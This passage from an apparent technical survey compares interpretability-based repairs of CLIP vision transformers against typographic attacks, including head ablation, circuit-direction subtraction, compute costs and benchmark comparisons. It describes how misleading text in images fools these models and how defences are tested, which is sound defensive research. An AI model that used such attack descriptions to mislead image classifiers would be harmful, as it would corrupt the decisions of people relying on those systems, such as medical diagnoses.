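The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, before and after the repair. The last column gives accuracy with a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them before the image reaches the unmodified model.

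| Model | Heads removed | No added text | Added text | Added text, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 |

The repair recovers 17 to 22 points of accuracy on images with text and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. It also transfers to three sets of images containing mostly handwritten notes, raising accuracy by 9 to 31 points. But blurring the text works better in every model. Blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify edits the model once.

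The repair also helped a medical model that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text cut the model's accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

Two further results suggest that the chosen heads carry text. After the repair, ViT-B's accuracy at recognising printed words fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-H's fell from 63.5% to 51.3%. Moving the chosen heads' attention from the patches to the class token also weakened the attack, and moving it back strengthened the attack. The researchers report no comparison with random heads, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the selection.

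The highest-scoring head in ViT-B helps explain why the repair reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs. It usually attends more to the patches when an image contains text. Hufe and colleagues inspected the ordinary photographs on which it also attended strongly to patches and found watermarks and copyright tags.

### Selecting heads without testing them

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, use a score that includes the values a head copies as well as its attention. They choose a random direction $u$ in the head's value space and let $V_j = \langle v_j, u\rangle$ be the value of token $j$ along it. The head's output along that direction is $F = \sum_j \alpha_j V_j$, and its sensitivity to the attention score of token $j$ is

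$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(V_j - F).$$

This is the earlier rule for how attention scores affect a head's output, applied to one direction. The method sets negative sensitivities to zero, then averages the results separately over the text patches, giving $m_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches, giving $m_{\text{other}}$. The score is

$$\frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{other}}}.$$

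A score of 0.5 means that the two kinds of patch matter equally. A head's final score is the average over many random directions and images. Liu and colleagues argue that some of these directions will line up with text because a single head's space is small. But because the score averages over all the directions, it probably reflects the head's general response to text patches more than the few directions that happen to line up with text.

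The method examines only the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In those heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself. Selection takes less than a minute on 1,280 images and does not require removing heads to test them. The threshold can be tuned on labelled data.

The next table shows accuracy averaged over five OpenCLIP models. The first three columns give results on existing collections of typographic attacks, and the fourth gives results on ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image editor added signs, labels and other realistic text.

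| Repair | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The new method has the higher average on every set with misleading text. The gap is less certain than it looks, because Disentangling and PAINT each contain fewer than 200 images, and Dyslexify was rerun with much less data than it originally used. Using the original results raises Dyslexify's averages on the first three sets to 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2%. In ViT-B/16, the two methods are almost level on RTA-100, at 68.7% and 68.3%.

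The two methods nearly tie even though they search different sets of heads. Dyslexify's highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6, which Liu and colleagues never examine. Information about the text evidently reaches the class token through several heads at different depths, and intervening on different sets of these heads can block much of it.

### What the head scores measure

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a follow-up from the same group, tests how well such scores predict the effect of suppressing a head. The researchers suppressed late heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered on images with misleading text. A text score similar to the one above had a rank correlation of 0.57 with this recovery in ViT-B/16 and 0.35 in ViT-H/14. The best score they tried reached 0.71 and 0.40. These scores are good enough to choose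 a useful group of heads but are a poor guide to the importance of any one head, especially in the larger model.

The follow-up also replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes. The head rankings stayed almost the same in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79), so the scores reflect the appearance of writing rather than its legibility. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the effects of suppressing heads about as well as real text did. Since the method places text along the edges of the image, some of the selected heads may respond to borders in general.

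The researchers further refined the repair by using the linear decomposition to measure the length of the vector each selected head writes to the class token. They suppressed a head only when this vector was unusually long compared with its usual length on photographs without text. For one selection score, this reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%.

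Hufe and colleagues say that repairs to the class token may not help systems such as LLaVA, which pass patch tokens to a language model. Liu and colleagues zeroed the selected heads' outputs at every token in the image encoders of seven such models. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points, far less than in CLIP classification.

### Subtracting text along a circuit

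Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find the edges whose activations carry the effect of added text in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They tried 29 words, kept 13 that often fooled the model, and searched for circuits for each one.

Removing these circuits completely could also remove information about the object, so the researchers subtract only the direction associated with text:

1. Run pairs of images, with and without the text, and record the output of each sending component in the circuit at every token.
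2. Scale each output to length 1, subtract the output without text from the output with text, and average the differences. This gives a direction $v_p$ for each component and token position $p$.
3. On a new image, measure how far the component's output $h_p$ points in that direction, and subtract some or all of that part.

The edit in step 3 is

$$h_p^{\text{new}} = h_p - \lambda\,\max(0, c_p)\,v_p, \qquad c_p = \frac{\langle h_p, v_p\rangle}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2+\varepsilon},$$

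where $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and a component outputs (3, 1). With $\lambda = 1$ the edit leaves (0, 1), and with $\lambda = 0.4$ it leaves (1.8, 1). An output of (−3, 1) stays the same because it points away from the text direction.

Żukowska and colleagues describe this as an edit to the circuit's edges, but the formula changes the sender's output. Their description doesn't make clear whether every later component receives the changed output. If so, the edges only determine which components to edit.

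The results use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Attack success is the percentage of images that the model assigns to the written word.

| Text added | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

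The researchers chose the strength of each edit to cut attack success by 90%, so the large drops in the first column partly reflect that choice. The other columns are more informative. Performance on ordinary images falls by a little over one point with the edits for large and small text, but by more than seven with the edit for border text.

The results before editing are probably wrong for small and border text. They almost equal the result for large text, yet in another table in the same paper, attack success averages 39% for large text, 61% for small text and 67% for border text over the 12 words with individual results. The unedited results in all three rows may therefore come from images with large text, which would make the large-text row the most reliable.

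The results also don't show whether a repair works on words it wasn't built for. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits separately for each word, and an attacker could choose any word.

### Early layers and random edges

Restricting the edit to edges that end in early layers still reduced attack success substantially while preserving most of the accuracy. A sum of direct contributions couldn't have shown this, because early components have almost no direct effect.

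This result is compatible with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the written word becomes readable from the class token only in the second half of the network. Early layers can process the text at the patch tokens before later heads pass it on. Because Vi-CD also edits the patch tokens, it can weaken the signal before it reaches those heads. But the experiment shows only where one can intercept the signal. Removing the visual traces of letters in an early layer could work much like blurring them in the image, even if the network identifies the word later.

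To test whether the choice of edges matters, the researchers applied the same edit to random sets of the same number of edges. As the edit got stronger, accuracy fell about as much as it had with the circuit's edges, but attack success fell much less. With random edges from outside the circuit, attack success hardly fell until the edit had badly damaged accuracy, and strong edits up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful. This is good evidence that the search found edges that matter for the attack.

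The random control was less clear-cut on RoCOCO, a test of matching photographs with captions. The test inserts misleading words for weapons and other dangers into the captions rather than the images, and counts how often the model retrieves an altered caption for a harmless photograph. Żukowska and colleagues edited the image encoder using class circuits for three kinds of gun, all with a strength of 0.4.

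| Circuit | Error before | Error after editing circuit | Error after editing random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 11.68% | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 11.68% | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 11.68% | 4.86% | 8.79% |

Random edges account for about 40% of the improvement. The circuits add a clear benefit beyond that, but comparing them only with the unedited model would overstate how much the improvement depends on finding the right edges. The share of photographs whose correct caption ranked first also rose slightly, from 40.4% to 42.0–43.5% with the circuits and 41.5–42.0% with random edges.

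### Which repair is better?

The published results can't rank the two repairs, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Dyslexify | Vi-CD |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model tested | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
| Classes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Search | Once per model | Separately for each word |
| Edit | Zeroes some heads' writes to the class token | Subtracts a direction at every token |
| Limit on the edit | Loss on ordinary images below one point | Attack success down by 90% |

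A rough way to compare the repairs is by the share of lost accuracy each one recovers. In Dyslexify, added text lowers ViT-B's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.9%, and the repair raises it to 66.8%, recovering 73% of the loss. In Vi-CD, the repair recovers 69% of the loss caused by large text. These shares are close, but the tests used different models, images and words, so the figures don't show that the repairs are equally good.

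A fair comparison of Dyslexify and Vi-CD would use one CLIP model and one set of photographs, with some words and text positions held back for testing. The two methods differ in both which components they select and how they edit them, so the experiment would also vary these separately. Researchers could select components in four ways: by Dyslexify's search, by Vi-CD's circuits, by each head's direct contribution to the written word's score, and at random from the same layers. They would then test both edits on each selection, zeroing what the components write to the class token in one run and subtracting the text direction in another. The first edit would apply only to the heads in Vi-CD's circuits, because Dyslexify doesn't edit MLPs.

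Each combination should be tuned to lose the same accuracy on ordinary images, say one point, before comparing attack success and accuracy on the held-back words. Blurring the text would provide a baseline. If subtracting a direction worked as well in Dyslexify's heads as in Vi-CD's circuits, the slower search for edges would have added nothing to the repair. If the circuits did better under the same edit, particularly on new words, their extra detail would have practical value.

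## Choosing a method: question, cost and evidence

The question narrows the choice of method before the required time and compute do. A list of attention heads to switch off may be all someone needs to stop misleading text from affecting CLIP's output. But a sum of contributions from late layers can't show where in the model text recognition begins.

| Question | Method | Weakest evidence that would suffice |
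|---|---|---|
| Which image regions fed the answer? | Token contributions to the difference between two classes | Deleting the top-ranked regions lowers the score more than deleting random regions of the same size |
| Which late heads carried a property, such as the background? | Head contributions, with text labels to suggest candidates | Averaging the chosen heads' terms weakens the property's influence more than averaging random heads from the same layers |
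| Where did the network compute a cue? | Patching with pairs of images that differ only in the cue | The same early components change the answer when patched on new images |
| What would happen without a given part? | Replacing the part and rerunning the network | The total effect, with a stated replacement, on the kind of images the claim covers |
| Will an edit be safe on new data? | Testing the edited model | Accuracy for every group on a new dataset, before and after the edit |

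Decomposition suits the questions about regions and late heads because these questions concern what happened in an actual run. It still needs the extra tests, since a late token can hold information from elsewhere in the image and a head's label can be wrong.

Finding where the network computed a cue is harder. Every cue starts as pixels, so some early component always carries the information the cue is computed from, and the image pairs have to define the cue narrowly. If we compare a photograph that has "goose" written on it with the same photograph without text, patching will find components that respond to any writing. If the second photograph instead has the same letters in scrambled order, patching will leave out most of those components and keep the ones that depend on the word.

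Researchers can find out what happens without a given head by replacing its output and rerunning the network, without a decomposition or a circuit. For 128 images, this takes 128 forward passes.

An explanation alone cannot show that an edit is safe. Ablating location heads helped on Waterbirds, but Yeo and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on photographs of animals in unusual habitats.

### What the computation costs

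The figures in this part are arithmetic from the sizes of the models, except where a source is named.

Decomposition takes one forward pass per image, so its main constraint is storage. Keeping every head-and-token vector from the last four attention layers of a ViT-L/14 takes 4 × 16 × 257 × 768 numbers, or about 12.6 million per image. At 16 bits each, that is 25 MB per image and 1.3 TB for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Summing over tokens first leaves 49,152 numbers per image, or about 5 GB for the whole set.

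Patching methods need little storage but many more passes. The next table compares the methods on a ViT with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, using 128 images or image pairs. The pass counts for EAP and EAP-IG follow *Beyond Patching*, with one extra corrupted run for EAP-IG. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

| Procedure | Passes per image or pair | Equivalent forward passes in total |
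|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1 forward | 128 |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 512 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 2,048 |
| Ablating each head in turn | 144 forward | 18,432 |
| Vi-CD on the merged graph | 2,041 forward | 261,248 |

The Vi-CD figure assumes one patched run for each edge. Żukowska and colleagues also set a limit of 900 "visited nodes" per search, but it is unclear whether this limits nodes or edge tests. The merged graph has only 170 nodes, including the input, output and attention-input nodes, so a limit on nodes would never take effect. A limit on edge tests would stop the search after 115,200 passes and leave more than half the edges untested. That would contradict their statement that Vi-CD patches every edge at least once, so 261,000 passes is the better estimate.

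Vi-CD works backwards from the output, so the layers before the edge it is testing still have their original activations. An efficient program could store those activations and recompute only the later layers, which would reduce the computation to about a third of this number.

A search for one class is practical on a small model. *Beyond Patching* reports that a forward and backward pass through GPT-2 Small takes 30 to 50 milliseconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. If a forward pass alone takes a third of that time and a ViT-B runs at a similar speed, the search's 261,000 forward passes would take around an hour, or less if images are processed in batches.

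The search takes a lot of compute when it is repeated. Żukowska and colleagues ran it 20 times for each of ten classes to measure stability, which comes to about 52 million passes. Each new threshold also requires a separate search, and they tried 15 thresholds in each setting when they compared pruning metrics.

Larger models have more edges, and each pass takes longer. The merged graph of a ViT-L/14 has 10,225 edges, so one search on 128 images would take 1.3 million passes.

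Ablating whole heads is a useful middle option. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* ablated each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP model in turn and measured how well the model retrieved images and captions. Removing a single head raised average recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads raised it further. This method may be enough for someone who only wants better retrieval.

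### What the human work costs

Decomposition requires people to interpret the results. The last four layers of a ViT-L/14 give 64 lists of descriptions to read, and someone has to write or generate the pool of descriptions beforehand. A language model can do some of this work, but its labels may be too broad to be useful.

Patching requires people to prepare pairs of inputs, and how much work this takes depends on the feature under study. A short program can add text to thousands of photographs, but removing an animal takes an accurate outline and a convincing inpainted background. Żukowska and colleagues could use existing pairs because their classes came from ImageNet, but a hospital studying its own X-rays would have to make them.

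Someone should also look at the pairs, since a leftover ear or shadow could change the circuit. At 30 seconds per pair, checking 128 pairs takes about an hour, the same as the estimated time for the search.

The method in *Beyond Patching* ranks components without corrupted inputs, but it uses a lot of memory. For GPT-2 Small, a run took only 1.5 to 3 minutes but needed about 50 GB of main memory and another 80 GB of temporary storage.

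### What a benchmark can say about the methods

The best comparison of localisation methods covers only language models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit-finding methods on four tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The tests used four language models, plus a small model trained to implement a known circuit.

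MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) scores a method on circuits of many sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold. Let $f(C_k)$ be the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from matching the model, so lower is better.

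Suppose we measure the faithfulness of circuits containing none, half and all of the model's edges. Method A scores 0, 1 and 1, and method B scores 0, 1.6 and 1. If we join the points with straight lines, CPR is the area under those lines, and CMD is the same area calculated from each point's distance from 1. A has a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25, while B has a CPR of 1.05 and a CMD of 0.55. B is better for finding components that improve performance, but A is better for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

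Exact edge patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it only on the smaller models. The table gives the CMD for the three tests of ordinary language models that included exact edge patching.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
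| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it was slow to run. It also tested each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Measuring each edge exactly on a few examples can therefore produce a worse circuit than estimating it roughly from more data.

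Information flow routes is the closest method in MIB to a decomposition. It uses no intervention and keeps an edge if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input. It usually beat random edges but did worse than them in 3 of 11 tests, and it was generally much weaker than EAP. The comparison favours EAP, though, because MIB tests circuits with the same kind of corrupted inputs that EAP uses to find them. On the model with a known circuit, information flow routes and EAP-IG both identified the correct edges with an AUROC of 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random edges.

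Later results suggest that combining methods helps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which edges to keep. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, this raised the CPR from 1.85 to 2.37 but left the CMD at 0.03. The published results don't include the slower method without the EAP-IG scores, so they don't show how much the scores helped.

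Another team found that some edges had positive scores on some samples of the data and negative scores on others, so they resampled the data and removed the edges whose sign kept changing. Together with two changes to how they selected edges, this gave some of the lowest CMD scores in the competition. However, the method did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The same sign check would be easy to try on image circuits, whose attention edges often change between runs.

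The rankings in MIB may not carry over to vision. EAP was nearly as good as exact patching on GPT-2's name task but close to random on ViT-B. Anyone planning to use a fast estimate on a vision transformer should first compare it with exact patching on a few dozen edges.

### Decompose first, then patch

Decomposition is cheap enough to apply to every head, while patching gives better evidence about what the model depends on. A combined procedure uses decomposition to choose which heads to patch:

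1. Make pairs of images that differ in the feature under study, and set some aside for the final test.
2. Decompose both images in each pair. A head's direct effect is its contribution to the class difference on the clean image minus its contribution on the corrupted image. Shortlist the heads with the largest direct effects, positive or negative.
3. Add heads with large EAP-IG scores, to catch those that act only through later components. Also choose some random heads from outside the shortlist.
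4. Replace each chosen head's output with its output on the corrupted image, rerun the rest of the network, and record the total effect.
5. Investigate the heads whose direct and total effects differ by more than chance variation between images would explain.
6. Patch the final set of heads together on the images set aside, and compare the result with random sets of the same size from the same layers.

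The random heads in step 3 are a check for important heads missing from the shortlist. If several of them have total effects as large as the shortlisted heads, the shortlist is too small or direct effects are a poor guide for this task. Li and colleagues kept half the heads in their language model at this stage, which is safer when many heads each contribute a little.

Steps 2 and 4 must use the same corrupted images. If one used averages and the other used inpainted images, the direct and total effects could differ even if no later component responded.

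On a ViT-L/14 with 128 pairs, 20 shortlisted heads, 20 random heads and 20 random sets for the final test, the procedure takes the equivalent of about 10,000 forward passes. Searching every edge of the merged graph takes about 130 times as many. The procedure produces a tested set of heads, not a circuit, so it does not show how most of the information reached those heads.

Studies of vision transformers have used parts of this procedure. Hufe and colleagues ranked heads by their attention to text before testing them by ablation, and Takatsuki and colleagues compared direct contributions with ablation effects on eight photographs. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the whole procedure to an image classifier.

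### Investigating one head

Suppose the procedure shortlists a layer 9 head in a ViT-B/16 that classifies zebras and horses. The table gives invented contributions to the zebra score minus the horse score, before and after patching the head with its output on the inpainted image.

| Term | Clean run | After patching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head in layer 9 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Head B in layer 11 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
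| Last MLP | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| Everything else | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Sum | +0.40 | +0.34 | −0.06 |

The head's direct effect is 0.25, but its total effect is 0.06 because later components made up for the other 0.19, or 76% of the loss. Decomposing both the clean and patched runs shows where this compensation came from.

Most of it came from head B. To check this, we can patch the layer 9 head again while holding B's output at its clean value. The score should then fall to about 0.34 − 0.13 = 0.21, provided the last MLP doesn't react much to the change in B. The MLP's change is weaker evidence of a backup, because it may have had less to cancel.

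Both columns should use the normalisation factors from the clean run. Any difference between the second column's total and the actual score after patching then comes from the change in normalisation.

If the result holds on other images, the layer 9 head normally supplies much of the evidence for "zebra", but the model can still identify zebras without that head. Removing the evidence would therefore require editing head B too.

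Now suppose the head's direct effect was 0.02 and its total effect was 0.21. This suggests that the head works through later components, and decomposing the patched run would show which components' contributions fell. If B's fell most, the next step would be to patch only the connection from the head to B, separately for B's queries, keys and values. This would show whether the head changes where B attends or what B passes on.

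If both effects are small, the head may still be one of several interchangeable heads, so it is worth patching a few similar heads at the same time before ruling it out.

The comparison could help explain a real model, such as the one in the chest X-ray study. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found heads that attended to annotations in their main model and in two others, a DeiT-Base and a ViT-Large/16. They call such heads a universal property of vision transformers, which is a strong claim to base on three models. Zeroing the head in the main model hardly affected the diagnoses, but they didn't report the head's direct contribution to them. If that contribution changed substantially when the text was inpainted, later components probably compensated for the loss of the head. If it hardly changed, the classifier probably made little use of the information the head took from the text.
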